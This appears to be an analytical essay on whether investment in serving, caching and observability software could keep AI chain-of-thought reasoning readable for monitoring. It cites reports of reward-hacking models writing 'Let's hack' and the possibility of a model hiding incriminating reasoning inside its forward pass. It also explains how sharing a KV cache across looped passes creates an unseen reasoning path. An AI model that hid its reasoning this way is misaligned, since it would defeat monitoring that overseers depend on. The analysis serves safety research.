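# Can infrastructure lock-in keep safety-relevant properties of AI systems in place?

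## How AI reasoning came to be readable, and what lock-in means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The leading models of 2026 use that ability to work through hard problems in writing before they answer. They set out plans, try calculations and start again after mistakes, mostly in words that a person can follow. This text is the model's chain of thought. Developers have come to rely on it to monitor models, although nobody designed it for that purpose. By reading it, or having a second program read it, they can sometimes catch a model cheating on a task or planning something harmful.

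A large industry has grown up around models that write out their reasoning in text. Economists call it lock-in when a technology persists because replacing it is costly, even if a better one exists. If the industry's investment locks in these models, AI reasoning might stay readable as a side effect, without any law or promise. That depends on why models reason in text and on when lock-in holds.

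### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To produce a new token, it turns every token so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the numbers at one position in the text can draw on the numbers at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats for the next token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

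In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but it cannot move down. If the model reaches a useful intermediate result at layer 60, layer 10 cannot build on it, even at the next token, unless the result appears in the token that the model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from rival laboratories and institutes, compares the written text to working memory. The text is the only place where a transformer can put a result and then use it from the first layer up. Because of this text bottleneck, any chain of steps too long for the stack of layers must pass through tokens at some point.

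A forward pass does an enormous amount of arithmetic, but most of it happens in parallel, and the number of steps that can follow one another is limited. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a measure of this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a computation as a network of simple operations on at most two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, in the shallowest network of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Opaque serial depth is this depth measured only between points where something readable appears. Their toy example, which has one input and two layers of four artificial neurons, has a depth of 9, with two steps for the first layer, four for the second and three for the output. Adding four numbers takes two steps because they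 can be added in pairs. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they found upper limits of 4,490 for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but its upper limit is only 2.6 times as high.

The formula behind such figures explains why. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for a standard transformer:

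depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (the length of the list of numbers at each position), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms round up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the width raises the depth only to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. But developers have been slow to add layers. Sheffield and colleagues found that, among models whose weights anyone can download, depth has grown little in recent years and no model with a chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000. Closed models are harder to judge, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be deeper than its predecessors. Developers got longer reasoning by letting models write more of it. A model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 forward passes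 in sequence, but its opaque depth is still that of one pass because a token separates each pass from the next.

Complexity theory partly answers how much this limits a model in practice. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently step by step have no low-depth solution, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that one form of planning is among them. This suggests a practical limit but doesn't prove one, because the theorem concerns ever larger problems and a real model faces problems of a particular size.

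### A by-product of the search for performance

In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Tomek Korbak said "we were lucky" that AI reasoning became readable. He recalled that at the start of the deep learning era, researchers expected capable agents to be networks that reason in vectors of numbers. People could have watched what such an agent did, but could not have seen its plans and beliefs.

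AI reasoning became readable by luck, in stages. Around 2022, researchers found that models answered hard questions better when prompted to think out loud. From 2024, developers began to train models to do this at length, rewarding correct final answers and mostly leaving the reasoning itself alone. Developers took both steps to make models more capable. The reasoning came out in ordinary language partly because models first learn to imitate a vast quantity of human writing, and they tend to keep using words as people do. Researchers call this tendency the natural language prior.

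Readable reasoning is thus an accidental safeguard, a safety-relevant by-product of a technology people chose for other reasons. Korbak and colleagues argue that it is worth having because a chain of thought monitor, a program that reads the reasoning and flags what looks suspicious, can catch misbehaviour that a monitor of actions alone would miss. Models that exploit a flaw in a test, for example, have often written that they are doing so ("Let's hack"). The text also helps developers notice when a test is broken, or when a model has recognised that it is being tested. On hard tasks a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into words, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity. On easier tasks it often does so anyway, which they call propensity. They say nobody knows how much of the success so far comes from each. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on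 readable reasoning, because propensity is a tendency that training can change without altering the model's design.

They acknowledge limits to their argument. A model could write harmless-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part inside the forward pass. The most serious harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably need long planning, but some dangerous actions may need hardly any.

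Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity fragile and list several ways it could be lost. Heavier training on final answers may let the reasoning text drift away from legible English. Developers may reward reasoning that looks good, which would teach models to produce it. Training pressure on the final answer can also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. New designs may let a model do long reasoning in its internal numbers instead of in text, which researchers call latent reasoning. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train or release. They do not discuss whether commercial investment might hold the present design in place.

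### Three properties that go by one name

"Readable reasoning" sounds like a single thing. It is really a bundle of three properties, and it helps to give each a name:

- **Emission:** the model produces its output as a sequence of tokens.
- **Dependence:** the model needs those tokens to get through long reasoning.
- **Legibility:** the tokens mean to a reader what they mean to the model.

A model can keep writing out reasoning even when it doesn't depend on that text to reach its answer. Korbak pointed out in the talk that on an easy question, a model can reach its answer internally and then write out reasoning it didn't use. A latent reasoning model could do the same on hard questions. Sheffield and colleagues treat such a model as very deep even if it writes tokens throughout, because its long chain of steps doesn't have to pass through them.

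A model can also depend on written reasoning that nobody can follow, for example if training pushes the text towards private abbreviations and odd uses of words. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave their depth figure unchanged in this case, because they wanted to be able to calculate it from a model's design before training starts. A regulator or customer can therefore infer from a low figure that long reasoning goes through tokens, but not that anyone can understand them.

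How opaque a model appears can depend heavily on whether its intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a recent Google model, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the opaque depth of this same architecture under two assumptions. The model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable standard Gemma if what passes from one round to the next counts as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it counts as readable.

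Dependence is the easiest of the three to test from outside. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an experiment in which 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), had to answer 43 sets of problems without first writing any reasoning. The problems a model can still solve this way give a lower bound on the reasoning it could do unseen.

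Lock-in would have to preserve dependence and legibility as well as emission. A program that delivers, counts or stores tokens works equally well whether those tokens carry the reasoning or merely accompany it, and whether or not they make sense. An industry could therefore be thoroughly locked in to emission while dependence and legibility are lost.

### The keyboard and the theory of lock-in

Economists' standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, whose early typewriter jammed when neighbouring typebars, the arms that strike the paper, clashed. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the clashes, and the gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines. Rival typewriters soon avoided the problem by doing without typebars.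 Two of them used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation has three parts. The first is technical interrelatedness. A typewriter is worth more to an office if typists know its layout, and a layout is worth more to a typist if offices own the machines. This leads to the second, economies of scale across the whole system, since each additional QWERTY typist makes the next QWERTY machine a better purchase. The third is investment that people cannot easily reverse, in this case typists' muscle memory. The detail in David's account most relevant to AI is that by the 1890s changing a keyboard was cheap but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. The layout that typists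 used was locked in, while engineers remained free to change the mechanism behind it. The layout stayed in use even after the typebars that had given rise to it disappeared.

The economist W. Brian Arthur published a mathematical model of lock-in, first in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in the much-cited *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose one technology and keep it. Half of them, the R buyers, initially prefer A. An R buyer gets a payoff of a + r·n(A) from A and b + r·n(B) from B, where a is larger than b, n is the number of earlier adopters of each technology, and r is the value each earlier adopter adds. The other half, the S buyers, initially prefer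 B and have a corresponding pair of payoffs.

R buyers will choose B once its lead exceeds (a − b)/r. If their natural preference for A is worth 10 and each adopter adds 0.1, that threshold is 100 adopters. Beyond it, buyers of both kinds choose B, so its lead can only widen. A might have won if a few more R buyers had happened to arrive early. The winner need not be the better technology, and a small tax or subsidy will not displace it. Economists had tended to assume that markets pick the best technology, but Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that this holds only under certain conditions.

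The model leaves out owners who could cut prices or subsidise early users, and any effect of later buyers' choices on a buyer's payoff. It also describes a race between two newcomers, whereas a challenger to today's language models would face an incumbent. Its payoffs still give a rough idea of that contest. To beat an incumbent with 1,000 adopters, a challenger with no users must be better on its own merits by more than 100 (0.1 × 1,000). This high threshold rises with each new adopter of the incumbent, but a large enough improvement clears it.

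Researchers disagree about whether QWERTY is a case of such a threshold keeping a worse technology in use. David relied on wartime US Navy experiments, which reportedly showed that the cost of retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout was recovered within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the record and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a shorter article for the magazine *Reason*, they explain that the Navy study measured the two groups differently. It measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test to the last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The study is unsigned, but Dvorak, who owned the patent on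 his layout, reportedly ran the experiment.

A better-controlled study for the US government in the 1950s favoured QWERTY. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY, and afterwards they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. The study was small, but a keyboard that repaid its cost in ten days should have shown an advantage even among twenty typists. Jane Takes On History's blog post *Battle of the Keys* (2021) also cites a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, though a laboratory has no generation of trained typists to keep a standard in place.

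In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past constrains the present, since firms live with durable equipment and people make choices that look mistaken only once new facts come to light. They doubt that markets often stay with a technology after a better one is known and switching would pay for itself, because someone could profit by bringing about the switch. They reworked one of Arthur's examples as a contest between two towns, in which every firm gains as more firms arrive and the town that is less attractive at first is better in the long run. If 100 firms will eventually come, a single landowner in the better town could spend up to 2,090 on attracting the early ones, against 1,450 for a landowner in the other. The landowner in the better town can therefore outbid the other and recover the money from the later gains.

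This is discouraging for anyone who hopes lock-in will preserve a safeguard. The more readily markets replace an old standard with a better one, the sooner they lose any useful property that came with the old one.

### When a rational firm switches

Past spending is a poor reason for a company to stay with a technology. The money is gone whether the company switches or not, so only costs from today onwards should affect the choice, although managers do not always follow this advice. Liebowitz and Margolis give the textbook rule that a firm keeps its old equipment while the cost of running it is below the full cost of new equipment, including the purchase.

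Suppose the old machine costs 6 per unit of output to run, while a new one costs 3 to run and 4 to buy, for a total of 7. The firm keeps the old machine because it is cheaper. When that machine wears out, replacing it with another of the same kind would add 2 per unit, bringing the total to 8, so the firm switches to the new kind. This kind of protection lasts as long as the equipment does. An AI developer about to train a new model is already replacing the model, so only the surrounding software, hardware and skills still favour the old design.

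The full condition for switching is short. A firm should change when

PV(G) > C + V

G is the stream of gains from the new technology, in lower costs or better products, and PV is its present value, which counts a gain next year for less than the same gain today. C is the remaining switching cost. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), divides switching costs into the trouble of obtaining, installing and learning the new technology, and the loss of whatever value came from using the same technology as everyone else. V is what the firm itself loses when a property of the old technology disappears. For an AI developer, V is well above zero because engineers use readable reasoning to find bugs and to catch models that cheat in training.

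If readable reasoning also lowers the risk of harm to people outside the firm, the firm's calculation leaves out that benefit, E. Whenever the gain from switching is larger than C + V but smaller than C + V + E, the firm benefits from switching but society as a whole loses. A law, a liability rule or a demanding customer can shift part of E into V. Lock-in works only through C, and it is a matter of luck whether C is large enough to make up for the omission of E.

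The case that lock-in protects readable reasoning starts from how much now depends on models writing tokens. Serving software stores results for every earlier token, companies charge by the token, and monitoring tools record text, so David's three ingredients all seem to be present. A new kind of model would have to outperform the whole system, including its shared software and trained engineers, not just score better on a benchmark. If each laboratory also expects the others to stay with text, building for anything else looks like a poor investment, and Arthur found that such expectations can strengthen lock-in. Recent changes in open models are consistent with this, since developers have lengthened the written reasoning and left opaque depth nearly unchanged. The protection would only need to last until researchers have dependable ways of inspecting a model's internal numbers.

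However, a developer pays the switching cost once and gains on every answer its models give, so the case for switching gets stronger as use grows. The large developers train their own models and run them at scale, which makes them more like the landowner who can pay for a move than like David's scattered typists and offices. They may not even need to leave the existing system. A model that runs its layers several times before each token still outputs tokens, so most of the software around it could stay the same while the need to reason in text shrinks, much as typewriter makers kept the keyboard when they got rid of the typebars. Legibility is even less protected, because ordinary training can erode it without any change to the software.

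## Serving and caching software: what it needs from a model

A company that sells access to a language model runs it on serving software, which takes in requests from many users, keeps the chips busy and sends back the answers. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source examples. If investment in existing software protects readable reasoning anywhere, it should do so here, because engineers have spent years fitting these programs to models that write one token at a time.

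### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a test is failing. The assistant sends the model its standing instructions, the relevant code and the question, about 8,000 tokens in all. A program called a tokenizer replaces each token with a whole number. The serving software handles only these token numbers and the model's internal numbers until the answer comes out.

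The chip first processes all the prompt's tokens together, layer by layer, in a stage called prefill. At every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. Producing these for a long prompt takes a lot of computation, as Ozeri and Harnik explain in *Inside vLLM's New KV Offloading Connector*, so the server keeps them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

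The model then writes its reasoning and its answer, one token per forward pass. Each pass has to fetch the model's weights (its parameters) from memory, along with the cached keys and values. Because the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, the server puts many users into one batch, so that a single fetch of the weights yields a token for each of them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopKV*, give the time for one such step:

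t = t₀ + (W + B × D) / R

In the formula, W is the number of bytes of weights read, B the number of requests in the batch, D the bytes of cache read for each request, R the speed at which the chip reads memory, and t₀ a fixed overhead. The paper's main test model is Ouro-1.4B, a small ByteDance model that runs the same 24 layers four times for every token. On the graphics card used, W is 10.07 GB, R is about 1,290 GB per second and t₀ is 6.84 milliseconds. After 8,192 tokens, one user's cache takes up 6.4 GB. The formula then gives roughly 20 milliseconds per token for one user. For eight users it gives 55 milliseconds per step, or about 7 per token. With eight users, the cache accounts for more than four fifths of what the chip reads, and each further user needs another 6.4 GB of memory, so cache size largely determines how many users a chip can serve.

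Answers vary unpredictably in length, so reserving one long stretch of memory for every user would waste much of it. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks and allocates them as a conversation grows, much as an operating system allocates pages of memory. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, units that process the earlier text separately. An answer on vLLM's forum, *Sparse attention (e.g., H2O)*, explains that all heads in a layer share the same arrangement of blocks. This rules out some designs, such as a model whose heads each discard different tokens.

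The programmer's standing instructions are probably the same as in thousands of other requests. The server can keep the cache for them and skip that part of prefill, but only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. Another forum answer, *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*, confirms this requirement. If a single token near the start changes, the server can't reuse the cache for anything after it, because later keys and values depend on earlier tokens.

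Reusing prefixes saves customers a lot of money. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab charges $0.15 per million input tokens for this model, but $0.015 if they are already in the cache. Output costs $0.50 per million tokens. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the model writes about 152,000 tokens on an average task, which accounts for 8 cents of the 59-cent total. Nearly all the rest is the cost of input, much of which is presumably the same growing history sent repeatedly.

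Servers also save time with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, accepts an average of 5.47 tokens at a time, compared with 4.56 for its predecessor. A related method, multi-token prediction, adds a part to the model itself that predicts several tokens ahead. It raises the speed at which vLLM runs Inkling, an earlier and much larger Thinking Machines model, from 140 tokens per second for each user to as many as 380.

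At the end, the tokenizer turns the numbers back into text, a meter counts the tokens for billing, and small programs called parsers sort the output. The launch command in vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* includes a reasoning parser, which separates the chain of thought from the answer, and a tool-call parser, which picks out instructions to other software, such as a request to run the failing test.

### Which parts need tokens, and which need readable text

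| Part of the system | Does it need discrete tokens? | Does it need one-at-a-time generation? | Does it need text a person can read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | No; images enter as lists of numbers | No; all positions run together | No |
| Generating output | Yes, as built | Yes, as built | No |
| KV cache | No | Earlier positions must stay fixed | No |
| Paged memory | No | It suits text that grows in order | No |
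| Reuse of prefixes | Yes; it looks for an exact match | Yes, as built | No |
| Batching | No | It suits short steps of similar length | No |
| Speculative decoding | Yes; the model accepts or rejects guesses | Yes | No |
| Billing | It needs something to count | No | No |
| Parsing tool calls | Yes | No | Only the call itself, and for a program |

As expected, almost nothing in serving and caching software depends on readable reasoning. Suppose a developer trained a model to reason in a private code, in which "banana" stood for subtraction and "Tuesday" for a failed test. The cache would be the same size, and the server would still find matching prefixes. A draft model trained on the code could guess the next token just as well, and customers would get the same kind of bill. The model would have to return to ordinary language for the final answer and to a fixed format for tool calls, but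 the serving software would keep working even if nobody could follow the reasoning in between.

Two of the largest savings, prefix reuse and speculative decoding, rely on discrete tokens because they check whether one token is the same as another. A model reasoning in its internal numbers would instead pass along long lists of decimals, which almost never match exactly. Developers have already run into this problem with services that pass a model's internal numbers from one stage to the next. These services effectively cannot use vLLM's existing prefix cache, which compares tokens and assumes ordinary generation, according to Good First Issue's *RFC*, a copy of a proposal for extending the cache.

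This gives emission some protection. If a model fed its internal numbers back to itself in place of tokens, and its developer had no substitute for speculative decoding, a user might get 140 tokens' worth of work per second instead of 380. To catch up, each step of the new design would have to run about 2.7 times as fast or do about 2.7 times as much work. The design might manage that, since one list of numbers can carry far more information than one word, but it would be difficult.

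A looped model, which repeats some of its layers before writing each token, does not have this problem, because it writes ordinary tokens that a draft model can guess and a prefix cache can match. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times, and according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026), it comes with its own draft model. The developer keeps both savings while giving the model more room to reason between tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) states that looping lets the model reason for longer without writing its reasoning down.

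### How the software took in earlier designs

Serving programs have changed a great deal since 2023, mostly to accommodate new models. One of the first big changes was support for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Servers needed new code to sort tokens by expert and spread the experts across chips. The French company Mistral itself contributed this code to vLLM within days of releasing its mixture-of-experts model Mixtral in December 2023.

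By July 2026, developers routinely announced support for a new model on the day of its release. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and combines mixture-of-experts with an unusual form of attention and short convolutions, which mix each token's numbers with those of its neighbours. vLLM and SGLang both ran it from the first day, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) describes SGLang's support. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, worked with Thinking Machines on the code and, with the cloud company Modal, trained a draft model for speculative decoding. Thinking Machines, like Liebowitz and Margolis's landowner, helped bring about a move from which it expected to gain.

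Serving software may be able to run a new model before it can run it efficiently. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, introduced a compressed form of attention that stores a short summary of each token's keys and values. The model expands the summary when it needs it, which takes an extra multiplication, as Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. But the memory saved depends on the server. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models on small budgets, points out that a simple implementation expands the summaries before storing them, which makes the model appear to need much more memory than it does. vLLM could run DeepSeek-V2 within a couple of months, but it did not store the compressed version until early 2025.

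The delay is shorter now but has not disappeared. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes how DaoCloud engineers set up GLM-5.2 on 24 Nvidia B300 chips. Their target was at most 20 milliseconds per token, but with 16,000-token prompts they started at nearly 40. They met the target after tuning how the chips divided the work between reading prompts and generating text.

Hybrid models change the cache more deeply, because some of their layers replace the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size state that each new token updates. State-space layers work this way, as does the linear attention in GLM-5.3-Flash, a 45-layer model that alternates it with compressed attention. The state saves much memory but complicates the rest of the system. A server can delete a rejected token from an ordinary cache but not from a state, where the token is already mixed with everything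 else. Speculative decoding then needs some way to return to an earlier state, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists a variant written for such layers. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some earlier tokens, also brought new memory code. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes a system that copies cache pages to the computer's main memory before the chip runs out of room.

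Diffusion language models depart furthest from generating text one token at a time. While a model such as DiffusionGemma revises a block of tokens, the keys and values inside the block keep changing, so a server can safely store them only once the block is finished. SGLang added support for block-by-block diffusion models in December 2025 by adapting its existing code for reading long prompts in chunks, since the rest of the software can treat each finished block like a piece of prompt.

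Looped models needed less than any of these. The server has to run a group of layers again and store each pass separately in the cache, so the memory manager treats 22 layers run twice as 44 layers. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, an entry in a software directory, reports that Thinking Machines lists vLLM, SGLang and two popular programs for home computers, llama.cpp and Ollama, as able to run the model. Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a guide to running the model on home computers, tells users only to pick a version of the software that supports looped layers.

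Customers may need to do even less. Z.ai's first looped model, GLM-5.4, has 78 layers and runs 28 of them twice. In *GLM-5.4*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes reaching it through the same web interface as Z.ai's other models, which follows a format OpenAI introduced. He wrote a small plug-in for his own tool and expects to retire it soon. A business that switches from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.4 changes the model name in its requests.

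### What looping costs in cache memory

Looping has a price, and most of it falls on the cache. For a model with standard attention, the cache needed for each token is

bytes per token = 2 × N × H × d × b

The 2 stands for one key and one value. N is the number of times a token passes through a layer, and H is the number of key-value heads in each layer. d is the length of the list each head stores, and b is the number of bytes per number.

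Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released in July 2026, has 22 layers and runs them all twice. The Kaitchup's *Agentic AI at Two Different Scales* lists eight key-value heads, lists of 128 numbers and two bytes per number. Although the second pass uses the same weights, the numbers that enter each layer are different, and so are the keys and values that come out. Raschka explains that the model therefore needs the cache of an ordinary transformer with 44 layers:

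2 × 44 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 180,224 bytes, or 176 KiB per token

A single pass would need 88 KiB of cache per token. With two passes, a conversation of 32,768 tokens fills 5.5 GiB, and one of 262,144 tokens, the longest Boss Zhipin trained the model on, would fill 44 GiB. These figures match one user's report in *Suitability for 8 GB graphics cards*, a discussion on the model's download page, that an 8 GB card fits at most 32,768 tokens. According to guideboardlabs' *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, the weights of a compressed copy take up 2.4 GB, which leaves almost exactly enough room for the 5.5 GiB cache.

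Larger looped models need more cache memory. Raschka calculates that Ouro-Thinking 2.6B sends each token through 192 layer runs and stores 1.5 MiB per token. A 32,768-token conversation would therefore take 48 GiB, while the model's weights take about 5 GiB.

Sharing one cache across all the passes would save memory. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) reports that sharing halved the cache but consistently reduced the gains from looping, so the team released the model with two separate caches. In the discussion on the download page, the developers said that sharing "noticeably hurt performance" and that they were looking at linear and sparse attention instead.

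Other developers still pursue sharing. ByteDance reported that when every pass of Ouro read only the last pass's cache while generating, the base model lost at most two points on its tests. When Zhou and colleagues repeated this with the version of Ouro trained to reason at length and let it write up to 8,000 tokens, its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell by 44.4 points. Small errors presumably build up over a long chain of reasoning but not over a short answer. But when only the third pass read the fourth pass's cache, the model lost at most one point. The damage depends on both the pass and the layer. In the third pass, borrowing from the fourth did less harm than keeping a separate copy at two bits per number for 21 of the 24 layers, but in the first pass it did less harm for none.

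### Why sharing a cache can weaken the text bottleneck

A looped model with a separate cache for each pass is equivalent to an ordinary transformer with its layers repeated. Nanbeige makes two passes over each token, and each pass attends to what the same pass cached for earlier tokens. No hidden chain of steps therefore goes through more than 44 layers, however long the text grows.

Suppose a server keeps only the second pass's keys and values, and both passes read them. On the first pass at token 101, layer 5 reads what it stored on the second pass at token 100, a result that has already been through the whole stack once. After another 22 layer runs, layer 5 runs for the second time and stores a new result that builds on the earlier one. Token 102 reads that result on its first pass. Each new token can therefore lengthen the chain of computation by 22 layers. After 1,000 tokens, the chain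 could be about 22,000 layers long, with no step passing through the text.

The model would still write one token at a time and would need those tokens to get more passes through its layers, but they could be filler. Korbak and colleagues argued that in an ordinary transformer, only the written text can carry a result from a late layer back to the first layer. In this model, the cache also carries it. A developer could therefore truthfully say that the model runs its layers only twice per token, even though its hidden reasoning could continue for as long as the text does.

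If the second pass read the first pass's cache instead, results would move only upwards and the limit of 44 layers would still hold. Nanbeige LLM Lab does not report which direction of sharing it tested. Much of the saving in LoopKV comes from storing each number in fewer bits, which does not open a new path either. LoopKV lets some early passes read the last pass's cache, but it keeps separate caches for the most recent 256 tokens, so a hidden chain could lengthen only once every few hundred tokens.

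A model may have such a path without using it. During ordinary training, a chip processes all the tokens of a document together, which it cannot do if the first pass at each token has to wait for the last pass at the token before. A model trained with separate caches has never had the path, and a developer who merges the caches afterwards hopes that its answers will stay the same. The risk is greater when developers build models to share a cache from the start. Dory-4B, an NVIDIA model, has a mode where its passes use the last pass's cache, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as trained for this. Reinforcement learning might then teach a model to use the path, because the model generates its answers token by token before the developer rewards the correct ones.

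Researchers are now trying to make caches smaller, partly by having a model's passes share one. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) finds that sharing works when a model's internal numbers settle towards the same values with or without it. Stochastic depth, a training method that varies how much of the network runs, helps them settle but isn't enough on its own. One model, Parcae 1.3B, settles on different values when its passes share a cache and gives worse answers. In tests on ordinary models in *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026), a method named TALA predicted text better than DeepSeek's compressed attention at the same cache size.

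These researchers share caches to fit more users on a chip, which saves money, and not to make reasoning harder to read. On one graphics card, LoopKV's most compact plan let Ouro-1.4B handle eight times as many requests per second as it did with an uncompressed cache, within the same limits on delay. This part of the infrastructure may work against the text bottleneck, because every looped model that reaches the market makes a smaller cache more valuable.

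### What a rewrite has to save

A company that serves models can compare the cost of adapting its software with the savings over a year. If S is its yearly spending on running models and g is the share of that spending a new design saves, the rewrite pays for itself within a year when

g × S > C + V

C is again the switching cost, and V is the company's own loss from less readable reasoning. The figures for C are deliberately generous assumptions. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each for a year cost $10 million, and chip time for testing might cost the same, so C is $20 million. This excludes training costs, which a leading developer will pay anyway.

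If V is zero, a company that spends $50 million a year on serving needs to save 40 percent. A company that spends $1 billion needs to save 2 percent, and one that spends $10 billion needs to save 0.2 percent. For the largest companies, almost any real improvement repays the work. Even if C were five times as high, the company spending $10 billion would need to save only 1 percent.

Savings of that order seem to be available. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, SMELT, which compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same size, cache and computation per token. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation to predict text equally well. A developer would recover $20 million of engineering costs after spending $294 million on training at the low end of that range, or $111 million at the high end. The two kinds of model cost about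 the same to run, so running costs would not cancel the savings.

The calculation is simpler for a customer. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini costs $0.59 per task, while Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model with the same overall score, costs $3.53. If switching to Inkling took $50,000 of an engineer's time, again an assumption, the customer would recover that after about 17,000 tasks. But little of the price difference may be due to looping. Qwen uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, while Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model that uses the equivalent of 5.4 billion, even counting the repeated passes. A customer who switches to save money adopts the looped design either way.

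V, the value a company places on being able to read the model's text, affects these results more than any plausible engineering cost. Suppose a company that spends $1 billion a year on serving expected to lose $100 million a year to undetected bugs and cheating if its engineers could no longer follow what models were doing. It would then need a saving of 12 percent, instead of 2, to justify switching. Most of that barrier would come from the value of reading the text rather than from the software the company has already built.

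AI may also be reducing C, since models can write much of the code that a new design or chip requires. The evidence for this is still indirect. Developers now test models on writing kernels, the short programs that make a particular chip run a particular calculation fast. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling 2 Mini, which runs on a laptop, comes close to a much larger model in the same family on one such test. Hobbyists got Nanbeige4.2-3B running on an older AMD graphics card with a modified copy of llama.cpp. Some features still don't work after a model moves to a different chip, though. vLLM's instructions for running GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips turn off one speed-up during speculative decoding because the model does not support it there.

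Cheaper code would matter most to smaller companies and open-source projects. If C halves to $10 million, the saving needed by the company that spends $1 billion falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, which would hardly change its decision. For the company that spends $50 million, the needed saving falls from 40 percent to 20 percent, only a little above the top of the range that SMELT estimates for training.

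## Observability tools and reasoning that customers cannot read

Serving software works equally well whether or not anyone can follow a model's reasoning. Observability tools seem more likely to protect readable reasoning, because companies install them to see what their models are doing. If thousands of companies debugged their products by reading the chain of thought, a developer who made it unreadable would break its customers' tools. This would be true only if the tools contained the reasoning.

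### What a record of a model call contains

If the coding assistant from the last section misdiagnoses the failing test, the company that runs it will want to know what it did, how long it took and what it cost. Observability tools record each call to the model in an entry called a span. Many of these tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for describing what running software does. According to the database company Greptime (2026), a working group began extending the standard to language models in April 2024, and at first aimed to record little more than the model's name, the number of tokens and the response time. Version 1.37 of the standard replaced the separate event for each message in a conversation with three fields, which hold the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages.

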